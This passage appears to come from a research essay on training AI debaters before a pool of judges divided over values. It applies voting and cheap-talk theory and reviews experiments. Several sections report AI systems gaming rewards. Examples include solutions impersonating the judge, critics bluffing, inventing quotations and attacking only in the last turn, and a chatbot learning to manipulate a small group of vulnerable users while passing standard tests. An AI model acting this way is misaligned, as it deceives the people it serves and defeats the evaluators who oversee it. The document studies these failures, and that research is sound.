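The original verdicts are identical, so training only on the votes in the first column rewards both debaters equally. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the columns. The judges' explanations are unlikely to help much, since Cohen's participants sincerely denied that the party label had affected them.

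To detect an 8-point gap reliably with this comparison, researchers would need about 600 human judges for each version of a debate. They can't show both versions to the same person, because that person would remember the first and notice the change. The test therefore measures only the average effect on a group, so it can't show that a particular judge's vote was free of bias. An AI judge is easier to test because it can read each version without remembering the other, as often as the researchers like. However, the result would apply only to that AI judge and not to the people it stands in for.

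A debater can also signal a group without naming one. In American debates about abortion, "unborn child" and "fetus" tell a listener which side the speaker is on. Replacing one term with the other also changes how the speaker describes the thing in dispute, so it changes the argument as well as the signal. Researchers can look for phrases that gain votes mainly among members of one group, but they can't always tell whether those people responded to the speaker's apparent allegiance or to the moral view the words express.

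### Whether identity can be separated from values

Some philosophers would object that the distinction between a judge's values and her group loyalties is artificial. Charles Taylor argued in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that people understand who they are through commitments that define what they find good or worthwhile, and that many of these come from communities they belong to. For a lifelong trade unionist, standing with her fellow members is part of what she values, rather than something she does because the union shares a value she worked out beforehand. On this view, if her verdict changes when a test removes the union's name, that is because the test has removed one of her reasons, and anyone who calls the change a bias is assuming that only impersonal reasons count.

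The test changes the label on an argument but not the identity of the judge who hears it. If the unionist cares about safe workplaces because of her years in the union, she will presumably still care when a rival party proposes the same safety rule. Most of her beliefs about work may likewise come from membership and survive a change of label. The test detects only the part of her support that depends on who makes the proposal.

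That part may still include sincere loyalty. She may think that members should back their union's decisions, even ones they would have voted against, because collective action would otherwise fail. A thoughtful person could hold this moral position. The label test can't distinguish it from reflexive partisanship, but telling her the result might. If she learns that the union's name changed her vote and replies that it should have, she is acting on a value. If she is embarrassed and wants to reconsider, the name's influence was probably a bias by her own standards. This applies Irving and Askell's reflective standard to loyalty.

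A debater can exploit even a judge's sincere loyalty to her union by misusing the union's name. It can claim the union's support when the union is divided, or mention that support only when its other arguments are weak. The judge is loyal to what the union actually decided, so a false or selective report of that decision exploits her loyalty without serving it. Both debaters can argue about what the union decided, since that is a question of fact, but whether the decision should settle her vote is a question of value on which other judges in the pool will disagree with her.

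## Arguing before an unknown judge from a divided pool

A debater that cites a trade union takes a risk if the judge might be an employer. But even without knowing who will judge, a debater can learn from thousands of past verdicts how opinion divides across the pool. It is then much like a candidate for office, who has to win over a mixed electorate with one campaign. Economists and political scientists have modelled that problem since the 1920s, and their models suggest which strategies a divided pool of judges would reward.

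### A moderate argument and a divisive one

Imagine a pool in which two thirds of the judges are type 1 and one third are type 2. A debater with an assigned side can make a moderate argument, which wins half the time before either type, or a divisive one, which wins 90% of the time before type 1 judges and 5% before type 2 judges. Its chances of winning are:

moderate: 2/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.50

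divisive: 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62

A debater trained to win will therefore learn to choose the divisive argument. Over 3,000 debates, switching to it raises the debater's wins from 1,500 to 1,850, even though its wins before the 1,000 type 2 judges fall from 500 to 50.

A much smaller majority would have the same effect. If a share p of the pool is type 1, the divisive argument wins with probability 0.05 + 0.85p, which exceeds one half when p is above about 53%. A debater that knew each judge's type would do even better by using the moderate argument only with type 2 judges. Using several judges per debate would also change the figures, in a way that depends on how the judges combine their votes.

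A divisive argument can be a good one. The case for abolishing slavery would have divided a pool of American judges in 1850. But training rewards an argument according to how many judges it persuades, regardless of its merits. If type 1 judges made up one third of the pool instead of two thirds, an argument that persuaded only them would win only a third of the time, and the debater would learn to drop it.

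### Judges who might change their vote

In this example, the divisive argument moves the larger group most. When a smaller group is easier to move, a debater has to weigh each group's size against how easily its members change their votes. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) analyses a similar choice in elections. Two parties promise taxes and transfers to groups of voters, and the taxes have to cover the transfers. Voters care about their own income, which the parties know, but also about things like ideology and the candidates' personalities, which the parties can only estimate. Each party therefore works with the probability that a given person will vote for it, which is called probabilistic voting.

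In equilibrium, both parties promise the same transfers, and a little more money per head would gain the same number of expected votes per head in every group. If everyone values income alike, swing voters do best, meaning the groups with the weakest expected attachment to either party. If the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, middle earners end up with the highest net income.

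A debater with a word limit distributes words instead of money. Say that 50% of the pool firmly favour legalising assisted dying, 30% firmly oppose it and 20% are undecided. A paragraph written for the supporters might raise their chance of voting for the debater by 2 percentage points, while one written for the undecided judges might raise theirs by 20. The first adds 1 point to the debater's overall chance of winning and the second adds 4, so the debater should write for the undecided judges.

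This kind of competition can have a fair result. When the parties believe that every voter's party preferences are drawn from the same distribution, they promise the transfers that maximise voters' total utility from income. In debate, the analogous result would be arguments that give every judge's concerns equal weight. But if some judges are harder to persuade than others, their concerns get less attention, whichever side they are on. In a value dispute, this penalises judges for firm convictions, including those they reached by careful thought.

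### Wording that each group reads its own way

A debater can try to say something that appeals to both groups instead of choosing between them. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) list politicians who won elections this way, from Andrew Jackson in 1828 to Barack Obama, who stayed vague on key issues in 2008.

Kenneth Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) models a vague candidate as offering voters a lottery over several positions. Suppose that type 1 judges rate wide access to assisted dying at 10, narrow access at 4 and a ban at 0, while type 2 judges rate them in reverse. One debater proposes narrow access. The other calls for "a humane approach to the end of life", which every judge takes as an even chance of wide access or a ban. The vague phrase is worth 5 to every judge, so it beats the clear compromise, which is worth 4. If the judges rated narrow access at 6, the compromise would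 win. Vagueness therefore works when people care much more about getting exactly what they want than about getting a compromise. *Ambiguity in election games* reaches a similar conclusion for elections in which one clear position would beat every other.

In Shepsle's lottery, everyone sees the same odds. An ambiguous phrase can appeal more than the lottery if each group takes it to mean the option that group prefers. Type 1 judges might take "a humane approach" to mean wide access, and type 2 judges might take it to mean better palliative care under a ban. The phrase would then be worth up to 10 to both types. The model in *Ambiguity in election games* has a pure-strategy equilibrium only if there are limits on what candidates can lead voters to believe. An opponent in a debate could impose such a limit by asking what the phrase means.

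In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required each AI debater to keep to one line of reasoning that fitted its general stance. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. The models were not trying to please a divided pool of judges, but the same rule would make it harder for a debater to use ambiguity to hide its position from such a pool.

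### One message for two audiences

Not knowing the judge can also make a debater more honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied claims that listeners can't verify and that bring the speaker no direct gain or loss. The speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and two listeners act on their beliefs about it. A listener can trust a private claim only if the speaker benefits from honesty in both states. When the speaker addresses both listeners in public, honesty needs to benefit the speaker only on balance across the two.

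Two listeners can therefore sometimes trust a speaker in public who would lie to each of them in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest it may apply to a politician with liberal and conservative constituents. In the opposite case, which they call subversion, a speaker who would be honest with one listener in private can't be credible once the other is listening. A debater might admit to a type 1 judge that a safeguard is weak, because she doesn't mind, but conceal the weakness if a type 2 judge could read the same transcript.

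An unknown judge is like a public audience, because the debater has to write one transcript for whichever type of judge reads it. Suppose the debater must describe a proposed law as either easy or hard to use. Calling it easy rather than hard raises the debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points with a type 1 judge and lowers it by 30 with a type 2 judge. A false description lowers that chance by 5 points, because the opponent sometimes exposes it. A debater that knows the judge's type should therefore give the description that judge prefers, whether or not it is true. But if the judge is unknown and the pool is evenly split, the two 30-point effects cancel on average, and the true description gives the debater a 5-point better chance of winning.

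With a pool split two to one, however, saying "easy" gains 30 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 10 points on average. That exceeds the 5-point penalty for falsehood, so the debater should say it even when it is false. The debater does better by being honest in both states only if type 1 judges make up between about 42% and 58% of the pool. Without the penalty, it would favour the larger group whatever the truth, and would be indifferent if the pool were evenly split.

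Farrell and Gibbons also found that a speaker may prefer to reveal nothing. For example, a manager with two candidates for one promotion may want both to stay in their jobs, and each might stay as long as neither knows who will get it. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment with human players by Battaglini and Makarov, confirmed that adding a second audience changes what a speaker communicates. Speakers also passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication.

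### Choosing what to talk about

A debater can also stay honest and clear but discuss only the considerations where its side has the advantage. The political scientist William Riker studied the campaigns over ratifying the US Constitution and found that politicians tended to abandon an issue once they couldn't beat their opponents on it, as Egorov (2015) recounts in *Single-Issue Campaigns and Multidimensional Politics*. If both debaters took this to its extreme, the one for legalisation would talk only about personal choice and its opponent only about vulnerable patients, and no judge would hear them test each other's claims.

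Egorov's model describes when this strategy works. Two candidates each campaign on one of two issues, and voters learn more if both choose the same issue. If talking about a different issue gives a candidate very little credibility, the second to speak has to address the first candidate's issue. Otherwise, the second may do better by changing the subject. Voters react harshly to a candidate who dodges a question by saying something trivial, but only mildly to one who dodges it by saying something important. A debater could likewise answer a point about safeguards with a powerful point about choice.

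Riker (1991) also argued that negative appeals help to attract marginal voters. Such appeals might work particularly well when the judge is unknown, because judges who want different things can still dislike the same proposal. A debater could attack a narrow law, expecting some judges in the pool to think it too strict and others too lax.

Later evidence suggests that real campaigns avoid each other's issues less than Riker's finding implies. Sigelman and Buell (2004), in *Avoidance or Engagement?*, examined statements from US presidential campaigns between 1960 and 2000 and found that the two sides usually stressed much the same issues. Kaplan, Park and Ridout (2006), in *An Examination of Issue Convergence in Candidate Television Advertising*, studied Senate races and also found more engagement than earlier research had. Riker distinguished campaigns from school debates and court cases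 because a campaign has no judge to decide what is relevant. An AI debate has a judge, who can vote against a debater that ignores a question, but in a value dispute what she considers relevant depends on her type.

### When debaters choose their answers

So far the debater has had to defend an assigned answer. If debaters choose their own answers, the pool influences both which answers they pick and how they defend them.

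The simplest case is a question whose answers lie on a line, such as how many weeks a patient should wait between requesting assisted death and receiving it. In the classic Hotelling–Downs model, every voter supports the nearest candidate. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) explains that the only equilibrium has both candidates at the median, the point with half the voters on each side. This result can fail if voters may abstain. A judge who must return a verdict can't abstain, so in this respect the model fits a debate better than it fits an election.

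Training could then settle on one answer, but the median may not be a compromise. If two thirds of the judges want a two-week wait and one third want ten weeks, the median is two weeks. A debater that proposed five weeks would lose two to one against an opponent that proposed two. The 2018 rules allow both debaters to propose two weeks, and when they do, neither argues for any other wait.

When answers differ in more than one respect, there may be no answer for training to settle on. Take a pool of three equally large groups who rate three possible laws out of 10:

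| | Wide access | Narrow access | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6 | 5 |

Group 1 puts personal choice first. Group 2 thinks only dying patients have a strong claim to assistance. Group 3 wants a ban and objects most to a narrow law because it seems to imply that the lives of the terminally ill matter less.

If every judge votes for the law she rates higher, wide access beats narrow access with the votes of groups 1 and 3, narrow access beats a ban with groups 1 and 2, and a ban beats wide access with groups 2 and 3. Each law loses to another by two to one, so a debater that answers second can win two thirds of the time, whichever law its opponent chooses.

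If a network in self-play settled on wide access, its other copy would learn to defend a ban, which would then make narrow access the winning reply, and so on. The game has an equilibrium in which each debater picks each of the three laws with equal probability. A person who asked such a system what the law should be would get an answer chosen by chance.

Such cycles are common in theory. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when positions vary along two or more dimensions, an unbeatable position exists only under very special conditions, which roughly require the voters' ideal positions to balance around it. For example, Lindbeck and Weibull point out that any division of money among three or more people with known preferences loses to one that takes a little from one person and shares it among the rest.

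McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that the cycles can generally be expected to cover virtually the whole space of positions, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any position to almost any other. McKelvey notes that the votes can even lead to a position that everybody likes less than some alternative. Debaters that keep looking for an answer that beats the last one could therefore, in principle, end up almost anywhere. In practice they might not go far, since Feld, Grofman and Miller found that it is much easier to move such votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it.

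Another way to limit cycles is to vote on one attribute at a time, which Shepsle explored, according to study notes on *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. Separate debates could settle who is eligible and how long they must wait, each at the median position on that question. The combined law might still lose to another combination in a direct comparison.

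Chance in the judges' verdicts may also help. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, an equilibrium exists if the parties are uncertain enough about how people will vote. The three laws show why. Suppose that judges vote less predictably when they care less, so that the probability of choosing law x over law y is

0.5 + 0.05 × (rating of x − rating of y).

Only each law's average rating across the pool now matters, and averages can't form a cycle. Narrow access beats wide access 58% of the time and a ban 55% of the time, so both debaters would learn to defend it. But this requires verdicts to reflect how strongly each judge feels, on a scale comparable between judges. If all judges voted for their preferred law with the same 80% probability, the cycle would remain, and each law would beat the next 60% of the time.

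It is therefore reasonable to hope that training will settle on one answer in some value disputes, but not in others. When it does, the answer reflects the opinions of the judges in the pool, so a different pool could produce a different answer.

### Learning to sort judges by type

A debater may not stay ignorant of its judge's type for long. Training on a mixed pool rewards it for responding to any cue that separates the types. If c is a cue, such as the wording of a question, the average reward is the sum over all cues of

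P(c) × (average reward for what the debater does after seeing c).

The debater can improve each term separately. A rare cue has a small P(c), so the debater will learn about it slowly, but P(c) doesn't affect which behaviour is best after that cue. The debater can therefore still tailor its argument to a minority that is too small to affect a general argument.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with chatbots. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and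 encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the gameable users' descriptions didn't call them gullible. In another setting, the model inferred users' political opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly with those opinions, however extreme.

Safeguards worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often helped but could also lead to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming to have made a reservation and started talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original. A debater that mistreated a small group of judges might likewise look normal in tests that average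 over the pool.

Williams and colleagues thought paid raters would be harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only tactics that work on average across all raters. They made an exception for raters who talk to the model, since the conversation reveals something about them. This exception covers any debate in which the judge asks questions.

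### What researchers have tried since

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to a mixed audience. The models wrote campaign statements for political candidates, and 20 AI personas chose between pairs of statements. The training data included only the statement from each pair that most personas preferred, so a narrow majority counted as much as a unanimous vote. In one version, the models also learned to predict all 20 personas' reasons, which amounts to learning how the pool divides.

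The abstract combines figures from different models, so the figures here are all for Llama. After the second kind of training, its statements beat those of the untrained model 54.9% of the time. The share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share containing populist rhetoric from 23.0% to 25.0%. Appealing to a majority therefore came with some loss of honesty, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the competing statements supported the same candidate and could not answer each other, so this was not a debate. The reported results also don't show whether the trained model gained votes by giving up on some of the personas.

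Each experiment with real AI debates leaves out part of the problem. Carro and colleagues came close to covering it in 2026, because their debaters knew nothing about the human judges, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy produced no improvement. But the topics were factual, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters also had not been trained on the judges' verdicts, and the judges were split about evenly, so there was no clear majority to appeal to.

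In the 2025 experiment where Carro and colleagues let models choose sides on moral questions, the persona described a single judge rather than a pool. Each question had only two answers, and once one debater chose, the other had to take the remaining answer. The debaters therefore couldn't meet at a median, and two answers can't form a cycle. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train models through debate, but on mathematics problems, with an AI judge instructed to ignore persuasive language and consider only whether the answer was correct.

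No published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters on the verdicts of a morally divided pool. The predictions about swing judges, vagueness, two audiences, choice of issues and cycles therefore rest on theory and on evidence about people. The predictions about moderate and divisive arguments would be among the easiest to test. Researchers could train one debater on a pool split two to one and another on the same pool with the proportions reversed, then compare how they argue for the same answer. Using AI personas as judges would make this affordable, but researchers would need to check the result with human judges, because personas didn't make AI judges' verdicts more like people's in the COVID-19 debates.

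## Whether the opposing debater can undo the tailoring

A debater that plays to its judge does so in front of an opponent that wants it to lose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on this opponent to expose deception. Applied to tailoring, their defence amounts to this argument:

1. The opponent can spot the tailoring.
2. The opponent improves its chance of winning by exposing it.
3. The judge believes the opponent and gives the tailored argument less weight.
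4. The opponent can't do better still by tailoring its own case.
5. So tailoring loses votes on balance, and training removes it.

The opponent can make tailoring useless without exposing it every time. In the earlier assisted dying example, a debater won 55% of debates when choosing an argument blindly and 70% when matching it to the judge. Suppose a successful exposure cuts the 70% to 35%. If exposure succeeds with probability q, the tailored case wins with probability 0.70 − 0.35q, so tailoring no longer improves the debater's chances once q passes about 43%. But q depends on several of the premises holding together. If the opponent spots the tailoring in 80% of debates, always points it out, and then convinces the judge half the time, q is 40% and the tailored case still wins 56% of debates.

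### A correction that works and one that fails

Suppose a debater is arguing for an assisted dying bill before a judge who cares most about protecting vulnerable patients. The debater tells her that a psychiatrist must see every applicant. The opponent quotes the bill, which requires a psychiatrist only when a doctor doubts the applicant's ability to decide. The judge reads the clause and votes against the bill.

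This correction was easy because the opponent only had to spot a false statement, without knowing that the debater had chosen it to please this judge. Pointing out the error also directly weakened the case for the bill, and the judge could check the error for herself. This is consistent with results on COVID-19 claims, where even sceptical judges did somewhat better with debate than with a lone consultant.

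Now suppose the debater says only true things. It argues that a regulated system protects vulnerable patients better than a hidden practice with no safeguards. The opponent replies that the debater picked this argument to suit the judge, and that it argued from personal choice before a different judge yesterday. The debater answers that there can be two good reasons for a law, and that it gave each judge the one she was more likely to care about. The judge agrees. Nothing she has heard weakens the argument about safeguards, and she is glad that somebody addressed her main concern, so she votes for the bill.

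Here the opponent detected the tailoring only because it had information about another debate. A single transcript rarely proves tailoring, since a sincere debater might also have chosen to talk about safeguards. Self-play helps somewhat because the opponent is a copy of the same network and can estimate what it would have done in the other debater's place, but this still gives it only grounds for suspicion.

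Exposing the tailoring also gained the opponent very little. An argument's origin is little evidence of whether it is sound, and a judge who votes for the answer she finds right has no reason to punish opportunism that doesn't bear on that answer. The accusation also used up part of the opponent's word limit. Even proof that the debater had argued against the same bill the day before would not reveal its motives if experimenters assigned the sides.

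### What truth-telling requires of the judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out conditions under which the true answer wins a debate between perfect players. In their main model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge updates her estimate after each feature. A debater's reward falls with the distance between its own answer and her final estimate, and rises with its opponent's distance.

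In the model, debaters can choose what to reveal but can't lie. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. They therefore assume that the correction described above succeeds, and they study selective truth-telling, which makes up most tailoring.

Truth does well in this model under some conditions. If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so neither can hide anything that matters. Results are also good when each feature is independent evidence about the answer. The judge's final belief, expressed as log-odds, is then

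starting log-odds + (total strength of the N best points for) − (total strength of the N best points against),

and the order of speaking makes no difference. When features have limited weight that shrinks in a known way down the list, the debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything.

Debate can also fail badly. Suppose a law is safe only if ten safeguards all work, all ten do work, and the judge initially gives each an even chance. If the law's defender has only five statements, it can show that five safeguards work while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then sees a 1 in 32 chance that the other five all work, and concludes that the law is almost certainly unsafe. On other questions, each new argument reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins. A debater can also stall by raising a plausible objection that takes its opponent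 several statements to answer.

According to Kovařík and Carey, a debate is probably not tracking the truth if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the rewards. Experimenters can check this without knowing the right answer, so they could use it on value disputes too. But a small difference doesn't show that the debate is tracking the truth. The order makes no difference in the example of the ten safeguards, where the judge is still wrong, or with a judge who always votes for her own side.

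These results hold only if the judge starts from the true probabilities, updates on them correctly and can check a disputed feature. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as someone who starts from the wrong probabilities. Under the log-odds formula, if such a judge is 80% sure of one answer before the debate and the best points on each side are equally strong, she is still 80% sure afterwards. The other side needs a net advantage in evidence of four to one to bring her to an even split.

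Enough evidence can overcome a poor starting point on a factual question, but in a value dispute judges also differ in how much weight they give the same argument. They have no shared way to calculate, for example, how strongly the value of personal choice supports legalisation. Two judges could therefore each respond consistently to everything they heard and finish further apart than they began.

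Kovařík and Carey also consider holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. If the complaint is about tailoring, the judge would have to decide whether it was unfair to appeal to something she considers important.

### Whether the judge believes the opponent

Even on questions with checkable answers, judges don't always use an opponent's criticism well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, debate gave no benefit. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right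 answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are hard to apply to values. Anyone who wants to say which debater is better at recognising the right answer on assisted dying must first take a position on it. The judge can't check whether protection matters more than choice in the way she can check what the bill requires.

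Experiments on political persuasion suggest that a warning works when it makes people doubt the source. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models may have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warnings reduced the change in their views by about 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference.

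Debate judges already know that both sides are trying to persuade them, so they may already have much of this protection. An opponent that repeats the general warning would then add little, but it can also make the specific accusation that the other side designed its argument for this judge.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a charge of this kind. In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people rated political advertisements, some of which matched their personality. On half of the matching advertisements, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. People found the matching advertisements more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference, although each study could reliably have detected a 5% reduction.

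This is close to the earlier test of manipulation, which asks whether a tactic still works once its target knows about it. These advertisements still worked, perhaps because people discount a source that may be misleading them but don't mind one that suits them. The comparison isn't exact, since Carrella and colleagues matched personality rather than moral values and measured how persuasive people found each advertisement. There was also no opponent to explain what the advertisements left out.

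Some accusations work without exposing a flaw in the argument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject. ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. People who read beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own party changed their minds 28% less than people who read no message. Those who read the accusation also wrote more and argued back harder.

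The accusation had no bearing on whether the economists were right, but it protected the mistaken view. A debater trained on verdicts might therefore learn that telling judges "this argument comes from the other party" works better than telling them "this argument was chosen to please you". It would then counter tailoring by provoking a bias linked to identity.

### When the opponent tailors too

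The opponent is also free to ignore the tailoring and fit its own case to the judge. Whether it should depends on how well exposure works. Suppose the first debater's tailored case has these chances of winning:

| Opponent's response | Factual question | Value dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Argues without tailoring or exposing | 70% | 70% |
| Exposes the tailoring | 35% | 62% |
| Tailors its own case | 50% | 50% |

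The opponent's best response is the one with the lowest figure in each column. On the factual question, it should expose the tailoring, perhaps by refuting a false claim. On the value dispute it should tailor too, because the judge doesn't much mind being addressed in terms of her own values. Training would then reinforce tailoring by both debaters.

The resulting debates would look balanced, since each side wins half of them. But if both debaters talk only about protecting vulnerable patients, a judge who puts protection first may never hear the argument from personal choice. This omission harms the judge but doesn't show up in win rates. The two debaters together lose nothing by it, because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

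Tailoring by both sides can still be useful. In the failed correction above, the opponent could have replied that the hidden practice affects few patients, while a legal one would expose many more to pressure. That reply would have tested the safeguards argument by the judge's own standard, and it would probably have persuaded her more than the complaint about tailoring did.

In an experiment within a nationally representative survey, Petersen, Slothuus and Togeby found some evidence that competition between parties helps people choose the side that best fits their values, by showing them which values are at stake in an issue. If debate works similarly, the opponent can counter a debater that draws a judge away from her values. Each judge would then return to her own position, so judges who disagreed about values would remain divided.

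### Training against a fixed judge

Researchers have begun to test what opponents learn to do in training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve the judges' accuracy.

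*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports a more demanding test. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. In one version of the training, the judge read only the proposed solution. In the other, it also read a critic's argument that the solution was wrong. The critic was a copy of the model being trained, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution failed to win.

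| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Its larger benefit came later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and about 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic.

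However, the critic did not become honest. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. It learned to attack correct solutions even when its instructions told it to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Giving the other side a rebuttal partly made up for the weaker judge.

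Another experiment in the same work bears on whether a judge believes an opponent who is right. It used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict on mathematical solutions. The critic improved only slowly. The model was capable of recognising errors, since a critic rewarded for classifying solutions itself learned to do so accurately. Even in mathematics, then, a model that could learn to identify the correct verdict had difficulty learning to convince the judge of it.

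In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, members of the team compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the model's first answer and discard the debate. This makes sense if the critic's attacks, fair or not, hurt wrong answers more than right ones.

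A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) shows that this can work well even when the judge performs badly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree at first and then attack in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Kovařík and Carey treat this advantage of speaking last as a warning sign.

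Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the reward depends on comparisons. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a model is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for an incorrect one. The two experiments differ in several ways that may explain why judge hacking was worse in one. The Google DeepMind team point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning.

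Without an opponent, a model can quickly find a fixed judge's weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge. After an average of 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the combination, the judge accepted at least 30% of the kind of wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any combination. Better judges were fooled to a lesser extent, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its advantage over the model.

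An opponent would help against a judge's moral leaning only if training taught it to counter the leaning instead of appealing to it. Training may not produce honest debaters, even in a game whose ideal players would be honest. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI systems on the prover-estimator version of debate described earlier, and the systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

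### Why these experiments need an answer key

In the main comparisons between debate and a judge alone, the researchers used the answer key to check the judge's verdicts, not to set the debaters' rewards. Without it, the steadily rising reward in the Google DeepMind experiment would have looked like progress, even though the model was getting worse at mathematics. Researchers training debaters on assisted dying would see only the reward, which would rise in the same way whether the debaters were learning to argue well or to please the judge.

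Some of the findings probably carry over to value disputes. Critics learned to use whatever won votes, even when instructed to be fair, and this doesn't seem specific to mathematics. Opponents should also be able to correct false statements about what a law requires or what happened in countries that adopted it. But an unfair attack in mathematics tends to hurt wrong solutions more than correct ones, because wrong solutions contain real errors for the critic to find. In a value dispute, it may instead hurt whichever answer the judge already dislikes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that without an objective answer, judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

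The Google DeepMind team suggest using a stronger AI judge as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without clear answers. In a value dispute, this would measure how closely the debates' outcomes match the stronger judge's values, which might be no better than anyone else's.

Petersen and colleagues assess the quality of a political opinion by its consistency with the person's deeper values, and this standard could serve as a different substitute. Experimenters could ask judges several weeks in advance how they rank protection and choice, then compare their verdicts on a tailored case with and without an opponent. If the opponent brought verdicts closer to the judges' stated rankings, it would have undone some of the manipulation. This test wouldn't detect a debater that flatters a value the judge would give up after reflection.

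### Rewarding the better argument

Another approach is to have judges vote for the debater that argued better, even if they reject its answer. School debating traditionally works this way, and people can often recognise a good argument for a view they don't hold.

If judges followed this rule, a debater would gain nothing by taking the judge's side. Suppose two debaters argue equally well, and the judge follows the rule with probability w and otherwise votes for the answer she prefers. The debater on her side wins with probability 1 − w/2, which is 100% if she always ignores the rule, 60% if she follows it in four debates out of five, and 50% if she always follows it. The rule would also let a good argument for an unpopular position win before judges who mostly reject it.

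But a judge's values affect how good she thinks a moral argument is. People who disagree about assisted dying can often agree on whether a debater got its facts right, contradicted itself or ignored a question. They are less likely to agree on whether a consideration is important enough to settle the matter. A judge who puts protection first may find an argument from personal choice accurate and consistent but still weak, because to her it rests on the less important value. Her leaning then decides the vote, even though she is sincerely following the rule. Belief bias may influence her further without her noticing.

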